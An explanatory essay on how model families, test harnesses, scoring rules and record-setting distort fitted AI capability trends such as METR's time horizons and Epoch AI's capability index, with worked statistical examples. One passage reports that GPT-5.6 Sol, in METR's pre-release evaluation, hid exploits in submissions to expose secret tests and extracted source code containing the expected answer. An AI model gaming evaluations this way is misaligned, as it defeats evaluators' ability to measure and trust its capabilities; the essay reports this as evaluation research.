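# How One Model Family or One Test Harness Can Distort AI Capability Trends

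## What a point on a capability chart records

To estimate how fast artificial intelligence is improving, researchers usually give successive AI models the same test, plot each score against the model's release date, and fit a line through the points. The slope of the line is their estimate of the pace of progress. The best-known chart of this kind comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures how long a software task AI models can complete. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of transistors on a chip, and that Jacob Steinhardt, writing about AI safety, compared it to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Both comparisons are slightly generous. A carbon dioxide reading measures a physical quantity directly,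 while the height of a point on METR's chart is, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, an estimate that others can criticise and improve.

A *developer* is the organisation that trained a model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A *model family* is a group of models from one developer that share data, methods or design, such as the Claude models or the GPT models. A language model on its own only produces text, so to repair a program it has to run inside other software. That software is the *harness*, which many sources call a "scaffold". It consists of the prompts, the tools the model can call, the memory kept between steps, and the rules for retrying and stopping. A model together with its harness is a *system*. A *task suite* is the fixed set of problems, in a stated version, on which an evaluator scores systems.

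### What goes into one score

A plotted score depends on the model, its reasoning setting, the harness, the version of the task suite, the scoring rule, the evaluator and the date. The label beside the point usually gives the model, and the axis gives the date. Readers have to look up the other five, which may not be published.

The harness is the part of a result that charts most often leave out. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) complain that publications credit the model alone for what the model and harness achieve together. One of their examples comes from SWE-bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. On a chart, those two results would appear under the same name and date, nearly ten points apart.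 Zhang and colleagues took the figures from a public leaderboard and did not rerun the tests, so other details of the two runs may also differ.

The reasoning setting is easier to miss. Many recent models can write out more or less intermediate working before they answer, and the person running the test chooses how much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) includes this setting in the names of its entries, such as "GPT-5-high" or "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64K thinking)". The table in a September 2026 analysis by the research institute Epoch AI lists "GPT-5" and "Claude 3.7 Sonnet" without the setting.

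Task suites change too. METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, the current version of its suite, with 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. It also dropped or rewrote tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on, and moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. When METR re-estimated 14 models, each one's result shifted somewhat. Because the tasks and the software changed together, the shift in a model's result alone does not show how much each change contributed.

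A model's score depends partly on how the scoring rule treats cheating. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, METR (2026) found that the model had hidden exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose a task's secret tests and, in another task, had extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's score depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. Even without cheating, the scoring rule must define success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's chart, converted graded results into a pass or a fail by setting a threshold for each task, meant to represent human performance.

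Much of this depends on who runs the test. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes its procedure. Staff try a new model on a small development set, pick a harness that suits it (the page names ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex) and fix spurious failures. They then run the main test set six times per task, with a limit on time and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and human reviewers check the runs that look like cheating. Another evaluator could reasonably make different choices at each step. Ho and colleagues use scores from Epoch AI's own evaluations, which have consistent set-ups, and scores that Epoch AI collects from elsewhere, which generally do not share a harness.

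Kwa and colleagues date each point by the developer's first public announcement of the model, which can come long before anyone tests it. By the time they ran their tests, OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3, so they tested the closest available substitute and plotted the result at GPT-3's date. Some models are missing from the chart. In September 2026, METR still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 on its page as recent models without a published result, and it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

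### Three things a trend might estimate

Whether any of this matters depends on the *target quantity*, meaning what the trend is supposed to estimate. Someone deciding which safeguards are urgent may want to know how capable the best available system is at a given date. An economist may care about the whole field's rate of progress. An investor in one developer, or an auditor of it, would ask about that company's rate of progress. People often use one chart to estimate all three.

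The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, combines scores from many benchmarks into one capability number per model, on a scale where GPT-5 is 150. Ho and colleagues estimate these numbers by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark rises from 0 to 100% along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty.

Epoch AI fits its trend to a *frontier series*, the models that set a new best score when they were released. The series for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, has thirteen members, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its fitted line rises 14 points a year.

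GPT-5.2 Pro had the highest score of any model available at the start of 2026, at 155.07. Readers can find this by looking up the scores, without fitting a trend line. Its place as the best model is still somewhat uncertain, because its 90% interval (153.04 to 157.24) overlaps with that of Gemini 3 Pro (151.28 to 155.05).

Ten of the thirteen models in the frontier series are OpenAI's and only one is Anthropic's, so the series can't be used to calculate how fast Anthropic was improving, which requires at least two scores. Epoch AI's full table includes the necessary scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.80 in February 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.48 in June 2026, an increase of about 16 points a year between those two models.

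Progress across the whole field is harder to measure than progress at the frontier, because it requires deciding which developers count and how much weight each gets. The frontier series implicitly counts only whichever developer is in front. Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 140.58 in July 2025, and Kimi K3 scored 157.33 a year later, a gain of nearly 17 points. Neither model appears in the series because neither set a record, so the line through the record-setters would look practically the same if Moonshot had made no progress that year.

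Some assessments explicitly cover a single company, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does. Its main figure, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Applying that estimate to the whole field would require evidence about other developers. Outsiders also have a limited ability to check METR's broader conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

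### From scores to a slope

The usual way to draw the line is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. If model *i* came out at time tᵢ with score yᵢ, and t̄ and y̅ are the averages, the slope is

slope = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − y̅) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

A point's pull on the slope grows with its distance from the average date, so the earliest and the latest models count for most.

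Raw percentages suit this formula badly. A score cannot pass 100%, so a line fitted to percentages has to flatten near the top even if the models keep improving at the same rate. Analysts therefore often convert a success rate p to *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)). At 50% the log-odds are 0. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 because it halves the failures. Log-odds are undefined at exactly 0% or 100%, and they can mislead when the real floor or ceiling for scores is somewhere else. Ho and colleagues mention that random guessing earns about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test and that errors in a benchmark can hold every model below 100%.

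METR's measure uses the same conversion in a different place. It starts from *human time*, how long a skilled person needs for each task. For most tasks METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, though Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the tasks where an expert's value had to stand in. For each system METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is a straight line in log-odds:

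log-odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, while h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. So h is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the system has an even chance of completing.

For an invented system with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6, the curve gives a 77% chance of success on a 15-minute task and 23% on a four-hour one. Its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

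The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work unattended. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their success varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The suite has few very long tasks, and METR marks any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities that bear on AI research as getting harder to measure.

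A horizon has no ceiling, and on METR's chart it has grown by multiples, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3 in the original paper. Such growth calls for a log scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples and steady doubling makes a straight line. If a quantity doubles every T days, its natural logarithm rises by ln 2, about 0.693, every T days, so

doubling time = ln 2 / slope

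Kwa and colleagues fitted the logarithm of the horizon against release date and got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The slope is 0.00335 per day, so the horizon grew about 3.4-fold a year. The fit covers models released from 2019 to early 2025, and the paper noted signs of faster growth from 2024.

However, equal multiples of human time do not necessarily represent equal gains in difficulty. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how hard tasks of each length are for AI systems, they found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and climbs almost in a straight line outside that range. By their estimate, going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart.

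### What the slope leaves open

There are decent reasons to trust such a line. Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the statistical model does not build in the exponential rise. Kwa and colleagues are also more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard batch of tasks pushes all the horizons up or down together.

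That argument works for errors that all the points share, but not for factors that change with the date from one point to the next. Zhang and colleagues go further in a self-described position paper. They argue that a single benchmark number is well defined only as a property of the whole agent, and that current reporting doesn't support using it to compare models or track the field's progress. They accept a ranking of models that all ran in one specified harness, but only as a ranking under that harness.

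The least-squares formula uses only dates and scores. If evaluators ran the models of 2024 in a bare loop of prompts and those of 2026 in a mature coding harness, the slope would mix the effect of the harness change with any general gain in capability. The same problem would arise if one developer's models filled the early part of a chart and another's filled the late part. In either case, most readers would take the whole slope for progress.

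## How a changing mix of models and harnesses tilts a fitted line

An invented chart shows how large this mistake can be. Developers A and B each gain 10 points a year on a benchmark, and on any date B's models score 8 points above A's. An evaluator tests three models from each, and A's happen to come first.

| Release date (years) | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 40 |
| 0.5 | A | 45 |
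| 1 | A | 50 |
| 1 | B | 58 |
| 1.5 | B | 63 |
| 2 | B | 68 |

The average date is 1 and the average score is 54. In the least-squares formula, the numerator is 37 and the denominator is 2.5, so the fitted line rises 14.8 points a year, which is faster than either developer improved.

### Where the extra 4.8 points come from

Let d be 1 for a model from B and 0 for a model from A. Every score in the table then satisfies

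score = 40 + 10t + 8d

A line fitted to dates alone leaves d out. But B's models came later, so d goes up with the date, and the slope on date picks up part of its effect. Fitting d against date with the same formula gives 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6 a year. Each unit of d is worth 8 points, so the slope of the pooled line is

10 + 8 × 0.6 = 14.8

Econometricians call the additional 4.8 *omitted-variable bias*. In general, if b is the developers' shared rate of progress, g is the gap between their scores and f is the slope of d on date, the fitted slope is b + g × f. The bias is zero if the developers score alike (g = 0) or if the mix of developers stays the same over time (f = 0). It can also be negative: if B's models had come first and A's second, f would be −0.6 and the line would rise only 5.2 points a year.

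The distortion is hard to see on the chart, because the pooled line comes within 4 points of every score and accounts for 93% of the variance. But a forecast from that line would be more than 10 points too high by year 4. It predicts 98.4, while B's models would reach 88 at their actual rate.

A one-time change in the mix biases the fitted slope less on a longer chart. If many models come out at an even rate over T years, and a share p of them comes out after the change, f is about 6p(1 − p)/T. A change halfway through a two-year chart gives an f of 0.75, and one halfway through a six-year chart gives 0.25. With an 8-point gap, the bias falls from 6 points a year to 2. Analysts who fit a short recent window to look for acceleration are therefore more exposed to this bias than those who fit the whole history.

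The same algebra applies on a log scale, where the gap is a multiple. Suppose time horizons actually double every seven months and B's are 1.5 times as long as A's. With f = 0.6, the fitted doubling time would be about 5.8 months.

Whether the 4.8 points count as an error depends on what we are trying to measure. If B had no models before year 1, the best available score rose from 40 to 68 in two years, and B's arrival was part of that rise. If B had an untested model at year 0, the best available score rose from 48 to 68, or 10 points a year. In both cases, 14.8 points a year is a wrong estimate of how fast developers improve.

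The standard fix gives each developer its own starting level, or *intercept*, and fits one slope for all of them. The calculation subtracts each developer's average date and average score from its own points, then fits a line to what is left. In the example, this gives a slope of 10. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) explain in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that such intercepts account for many omitted variables at once, without implausibly assuming that those variables are unrelated to the ones in the model. They usually also make the slope less precise. In the example, the sum of squared date differences falls from 2.5 to 1, so for the same noise in the scores, the slope's standard error (the typical size of its random error) grows by a factor of about 1.6.

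There is decent evidence that model families differ in level. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) predict a model's skills from its size, the amount of training data and a term shared across its family. They fitted this to hundreds of open models on 12 benchmarks and concluded that patterns specific to skills, benchmarks and families describe the scores better than a single scaling law does. The shared term has a separate value for each skill, so a family that is 8 points ahead in mathematics may have no lead in following instructions. Their model does not include release dates, so it supports giving each family its own intercept but does not show how much those intercepts change a trend.

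### A new harness halfway

Now suppose all six models come from one developer. The evaluator runs the first three in an old harness and the last three in a new one that adds 8 points. The scores are again 40, 45, 50, 58, 63 and 68, and the line again rises 14.8 points a year. The two charts are identical, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from dates and scores alone. If the evaluator recorded the harness, fitting a separate intercept for each harness brings the slope back to 10 points a year. A step of 8 points is plausible, since the two published SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 differ by nearly ten.

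This repair requires a clear switch from one harness to another. Evaluators can also improve a harness gradually, rewording a prompt or adding a tool before each release. If those improvements add 3 points a year, a true rate of 10 points a year becomes a fitted rate of 13, with no visible step in the scores. Adding an intercept for every version of the harness would not help, because each version would have only one model, which makes the slope impossible to estimate.

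### When developer and harness change together

Evaluators may choose a different harness for each developer's models, as METR's procedure allows. Suppose A's models run only in harness 1 and B's only in harness 2. The 8-point gap is then the sum of a developer effect and a harness effect. A split of 3 and 5 fits the scores as well as 8 and 0, or 12 and −4. Statisticians call such effects *aliased*. MacKinnon and colleagues describe the same problem in studies of policies and treatments. If a treatment covers whole groups, an analyst cannot estimate its effect and also give each group an intercept, because group membership fully determines treatment, which makes the two sets of variables perfectly collinear.

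Aliasing interferes more with explaining the gap between developers than with estimating the slope. Fitting a separate intercept for each pairing of developer and harness still gives a slope of 10 here, because the harness stayed the same across each developer's three models. But the analyst can't tell how much of B's lead would remain if B's models ran in harness 1.

A *bridging run* separates the two effects by testing one model in both harnesses. MacKinnon and colleagues note that the collinearity goes away when only some of a group's observations receive the treatment, as happens in a bridging run. Suppose the evaluator reruns B's year-1 model in harness 1, where it scores 53 instead of 58. The harness then accounts for 5 points of the 8-point gap, and the other 3 are the difference between B's model and A's model of the same date in the same harness.

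One run is weak evidence. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, more than half of the estimated effect. Averaging the difference over four bridging models would reduce the standard deviation to 1.4 points.

The calculation also assumes that harness 2 helps A's models as much as B's. If so, A's year-1 model would score 55 in harness 2. Suppose the evaluator tests it and gets 51.

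| Year-1 model | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's | 50 | 51 |
| B's | 53 | 58 |

Harness 2 adds 5 points to B's model and 1 point to A's. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the harness's effect depends on which model it is paired with. B leads by 3 points in harness 1 and by 7 in harness 2, so no single number describes the gap between the developers. An evaluator who had stopped after the first bridging run would have had only three of the four scores and could not have detected the interaction.

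Interactions with date are worse for a trend, because they change the slope even when each developer keeps to one harness. Newer models may be better at using a harness's tools, for example. Suppose harness 2 adds 5 points to B's model of year 1, 8 points to the next and 11 to the last. In harness 1 those models would have scored 53, 55 and 57, a gain of 4 points a year instead of 10. Each rate is correct for B's models in that harness. A single bridging run on the year 1 model would find a 5-point effect, and subtracting 5 from all three scores would leave the slope at 10 points a year. Only bridging runs on models from several dates could reveal that the effect grows.

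### How much evidence related models provide

Even an unbiased slope is uncertain, and the usual formula for that uncertainty treats every point as independent. Models from one family are not independent, because they share data and methods. If a company's data happens to suit a benchmark, several of its models will probably score above the line.

The *Moulton factor* estimates how much this matters. It gives the ratio between the true variance of the slope and the variance that the ordinary formula reports. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, write it in a form that for a chart of models becomes

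variance ratio = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ_date × ρ_error

where m is the number of models per developer. The correlation ρ_error measures how far one developer's models tend to miss the line in the same direction. The correlation ρ_date measures how much one developer's release dates bunch together compared with the dates on the whole chart.

With 12 models from 3 developers, m = 4. If ρ_date = 0.5 and ρ_error = 0.6, the factor is 1 + 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.9. The 12 points then carry about as much information on the slope as 6 independent ones, and the correct standard error is 38% larger than the reported one.

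Testing more models from the same three companies adds little information. With 20 models from each and the same correlations, the factor is 6.7, so the 60 points are equivalent to about 9 independent ones. That number cannot exceed 10, however many models those companies release. Sixty models from 15 developers, four from each, would be equivalent to about 32 independent points.

Even weak correlations matter in large groups. Cameron and Miller describe an example from Moulton's *An Illustration of a Pitfall in Estimating the Effects of Aggregate Variables* (1990), which used the earnings of 18,946 people in 49 American states. The errors within a state had a correlation of only 0.032. But the variables of interest were the same for everyone in a state, and the average state had 387 people in the sample, so the correct variances were 13.3 times the ordinary ones and the correct standard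 errors were 3.7 times the ordinary ones.

The factor can also fall below 1. *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) simulated 40 groups of 10 observations, with an error correlation of 0.771 within groups. The factor was 7.94 for a variable that was constant within each group and 0.229 for one that varied only within groups. On a capability chart, the first case corresponds to developers that each release all their models at one time, and the second to developers whose models have the same average release date. An evaluator who tests every developer's models across the whole period therefore gets a more precise slope and avoids the bias from a changing mix.

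The formula is exact only if the groups are equal in size and the variable is constant within each of them. It can also miss dependence entirely. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) simulated 100 groups in which both correlations were about 0.001, so the factor implied almost no correction. But the standard error was 0.100 when it allowed for grouping and 0.004 when it did not, because the true effect was +1 in half of the groups and −1 in the other half. Effects would also differ across groups in a capability chart if some developers improved much faster than others.

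Abadie and colleagues argue that the smaller figure was right in their simulation because the sample included every group in the population and chance alone decided which units received the treatment. They leave data collected over time to future work, but whether the sample includes every group seems relevant here too. Differences between the rates of the three developers on a chart are part of the answer if the question concerns only those developers, but a source of uncertainty if the three represent a wider field.

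Separate intercepts don't always remove the dependence either. MacKinnon and colleagues show that the intercepts remove it only if whatever a group shares affects all its members equally. If a new dataset helped a company's large models more than its small ones, for example, some correlation would remain.

Software can adjust standard errors for grouping without assuming any particular correlation, but the method needs many groups. In *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, MacKinnon (2026) stresses that the number of groups matters far more than the number of observations. Cameron and Miller say that "few" can mean anything below 20 to 50 groups, depending on the situation, and capability charts often have fewer than ten developers. By the usual convention, a 95% interval based on three groups extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of about 2, and even that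 may be unreliable. MacKinnon is especially wary of samples in which one group supplies more than half the observations. Epoch AI's frontier series is one such sample, since ten of its thirteen models are from OpenAI.

### The luck in a record score

A frontier series has a further problem, because a model enters it by scoring higher than the others. Some of that lead may be luck. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value tends to disappoint, even if each estimate is right on average. Their results for options of equal true value, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces, give the average excess of the highest estimate over the truth:

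| Number of estimates | Average excess (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

Suppose an evaluator tests one model at the start of a chart and five equally capable ones two years later, with a random error of 2 points in each score. On average, the first score is correct but the highest later score is 2.3 points too high, which adds almost 1.2 points a year to the measured rise. If the evaluator had tested five models both times, both top scores would be equally inflated on average, and the measured rise would be correct on average.

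A running record, meaning the highest score so far, tends to rise even when models aren't improving and the rate of testing is steady. If an evaluator tests ten equally capable models one after another, the record after the tenth is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the first score.

*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) shows how luck alone can produce a high score when many programs are tried. A program that guesses 20 coin flips has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right. If 1,000 such programs guess independently, there is an 18% chance that at least one does so, and the owner of that program might announce that coin flips are predictable.

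Real models are rarely so evenly matched. If the better of two models is truly two standard deviations ahead, the average excess falls from 0.56 to about 0.21, because the better model usually scores highest anyway. Positively correlated errors also reduce the bias, because an error that raises all the scores together doesn't change which model scores highest. Møllersen and Holsbø note that independent teams often build on related models trained on the same data. Correlated errors make such models weaker evidence about a slope, but they also make the models' best score less inflated.

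The effect looks small for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 90% interval for GPT-5.2 Pro extends about 2.1 points on either side, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 1.3. If five equally capable models had independent errors of that size, the record would be about 1.5 points too high. Epoch AI's fitted line climbs that much in five or six weeks, so luck could easily determine which model counts as the leader. But even if the bias grew from nothing to 1.5 points over the 21 months of the series, it would add less than a point a year to a slope of 14 points a year. The bias would matter more on a benchmark with few tasks, because its scores would be noisier.

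### Why the newest point moves the line

The *leverage* of a point measures how closely the fitted line follows it. For a straight line through n points,

leverage of point i = 1/n + (tᵢ − t̄)² / Σ(tⱼ − t̄)²

On the six-point chart, leverage is 0.57 for the first and last scores and 0.17 for the two at year 1. Raising the last score by 5 points would increase the slope by 2 points a year. Raising either score at year 1 by the same amount would not change the slope.

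By this formula, the oldest point has as much leverage as the newest. But the oldest score was already in the previous fit, while each new release adds a score at the end of the chart, where a single score affects the line most. Evaluators have also had the least time to check that new score.

A point with high leverage may still have little effect on the slope. MacKinnon and colleagues call a group of observations influential if leaving it out changes the estimate a lot. Leaving out the last of the six points only raises the slope from 14.8 to 15.5, because that point was already close to the line. Leaving out all three of B's models lowers the slope from 14.8 to 10.

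For this reason, it makes sense to add up leverage by developer. MacKinnon recommends *partial leverage*, which for a fitted trend is each group's share of the sum of squared date differences. When the shares are very uneven, the data contain fewer useful groups than they seem to. One of his example samples has 50 groups but an "effective number" of only 11.2, and he would expect trouble estimating its uncertainty.

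In a hypothetical set of 13 models released two months apart, the last three come from one developer. Those three are 23% of the models but have 42% of the partial leverage, while the three in the middle of the chart have about 1%. If the last three ran in a new harness that added 5 points to each score, the fitted slope would rise by about 2.5 points a year. Adding 5 points to each of the middle three instead would raise the line slightly and leave its slope unchanged.

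## How developers' strengths and missing scores enter a combined index

Many of the models on a long-run chart have no benchmark in common. Once the best models score close to 100% on a benchmark, evaluators move on to harder ones, and few people go back to run old models on them. Combined indices place all the models on one scale, even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. But a model's position then depends partly on which benchmarks it has scores for. This can distort a trend because developers' models have different strengths and developers choose which results to publish.

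### Linking models through shared benchmarks

The S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues fit to the scores has this formula:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The curve resembles METR's, but the difficulty comes from the scores instead of how long people take to complete the tasks.

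A steep slope means a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks), which has a slope of 0.08, with ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles), which is equally difficult but has a slope of 0.21. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

The formula makes it possible to compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as other models connect them. In this invented case, both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0.

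| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | not tested | 73% |

Old's score implies a capability of 0, and Middle's 88% implies a capability of 2. Middle gets 27% on the hard benchmark, which is −1 in log-odds, so that benchmark has a difficulty of 3. New's 73% on it is +1 in log-odds, so New's capability is 4.

These estimates depend on Middle's score on the hard benchmark. If Middle's developer had trained it heavily on that kind of task, raising its log-odds there by 1, Middle would score 50% instead of 27%, and the benchmark's estimated difficulty would be 2. New would still score 73%, but its estimated capability would be 3, making the measured progress from Old to New a quarter smaller. One developer's strength on a type of task can therefore change the position of another developer's model on the index.

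Real data have many more links, which reduces the influence of any one model. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings and an average of about seven scores per model. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, and found more outliers when they relaxed that rule. The current index requires at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after normalisation, because scores near either end provide little information about which model is better.

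The index's scale is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving every benchmark's slope. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. If new results shrank the underlying distance between those two by 10% and changed nothing else, every trend on the chart would become 11% steeper, and a trend of 14 points a year would become 15.6. The ratios between trends in the same fit would not change. Epoch AI advises readers to ignore the absolute slope of a trend and look only at relative changes.

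Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by least squares. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. In both versions, the scores are the only data, and the formula has no term for the developer. If Claude models are better at coding than at everything else, the difference must either remain as error or shift the estimates of the models' capability or the coding benchmarks' difficulty.

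### The component that looks like Claude

A single number describes most scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.81, so the formula accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in scores. Epoch AI also compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

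Some of that agreement arises because the benchmarks cover many years of models, and almost any test would rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering a narrow window may disagree more. Analysts looking for a recent acceleration have to use a narrow window.

The formula's errors vary partly by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for multimodal tasks.

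Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses *principal component analysis* to look for such patterns. This method builds weighted sums of the benchmark scores, called components. The first captures as much of the variation between models as a single weighted sum can, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

The researcher kept only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. If a model had results at several reasoning settings, he used its best score. Many scores were still missing, so he estimated each one from the scores of the five most similar models, working in log-odds and giving closer models more weight.

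The first component captured about half the variance. The twelve benchmarks that account for 80% of its weight all have positive weights of similar size, from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A model that scores high on this component does well on nearly every benchmark, so the researcher calls it general capability.

He then compared the components with those from random data of the same shape. Only the second of the remaining components stood out, and it was borderline. These benchmarks account for over 80% of its weight:

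| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building in a factory game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Physics puzzles in pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

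A high value on this component means that a model is good at *agentic* tasks, in which it takes many steps with tools, and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models had the five highest values: both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's models had the five lowest: GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o mini and two versions of GPT-4o. The name "Claudiness" fits these results, but the component could just as well be a contrast between Anthropic and OpenAI.

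These ten models are not independent evidence, because each group of five shares a developer. The estimated scores may also have made the pattern look stronger. The models most similar to a Claude model are probably other Claude models, so estimating a missing score from similar models would make the family look more uniform than it is.

The researcher asks why one component captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores, and describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

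If one ability drives all benchmark scores, a handful of benchmarks would place a model about as well as forty, and missing scores would only make the estimate less precise. If the abilities are separate, a model's position depends on which abilities its benchmarks cover.

Claudiness slightly favours the contingent view because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The researcher says this evidence is not very strong. He gives more weight to the money developers spend on specialised training data, though they might spend it even if training on one task helped a great deal with others. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for. If scores on it followed general capability, that would support the deep view. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which benchmarks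 are unusual. He also suspects that benchmarks on which top models do badly get more attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

Later results support the coding half of the pattern better than the mathematics half. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* re-estimates a model's capability from its mathematics or software scores alone, while keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude's advantage in software has persisted across most generations. Its deficit in mathematics may be shrinking, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within a point of their general scores.

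A constant advantage raises all of a family's scores equally and doesn't change the slope of its trend, but a shrinking deficit makes the slope steeper. If a family trails by 6 points in mathematics, which makes up a third of an index, and catches up over two years, its overall score rises by an extra point a year. The models did get better at mathematics, but they can close that gap only once, so a forecast that extends the slope will be too high.

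Epoch AI puts each domain score on the same scale as the general index by fixing the same two models at 130 and 150. This forces every domain to rise at the same overall pace, so the domain scores cannot show whether AI in general is improving faster at software than at mathematics. They can still show whether one model family is moving ahead of the others or falling behind.

### Family terms in scaling laws

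Research on *scaling laws*, which predict a model's performance from its size and amount of training data, has dealt with family differences more directly. Some earlier laws had no term for the family. Others gave each family its own starting level and slope, which are hard to estimate when a family has only three to five models.

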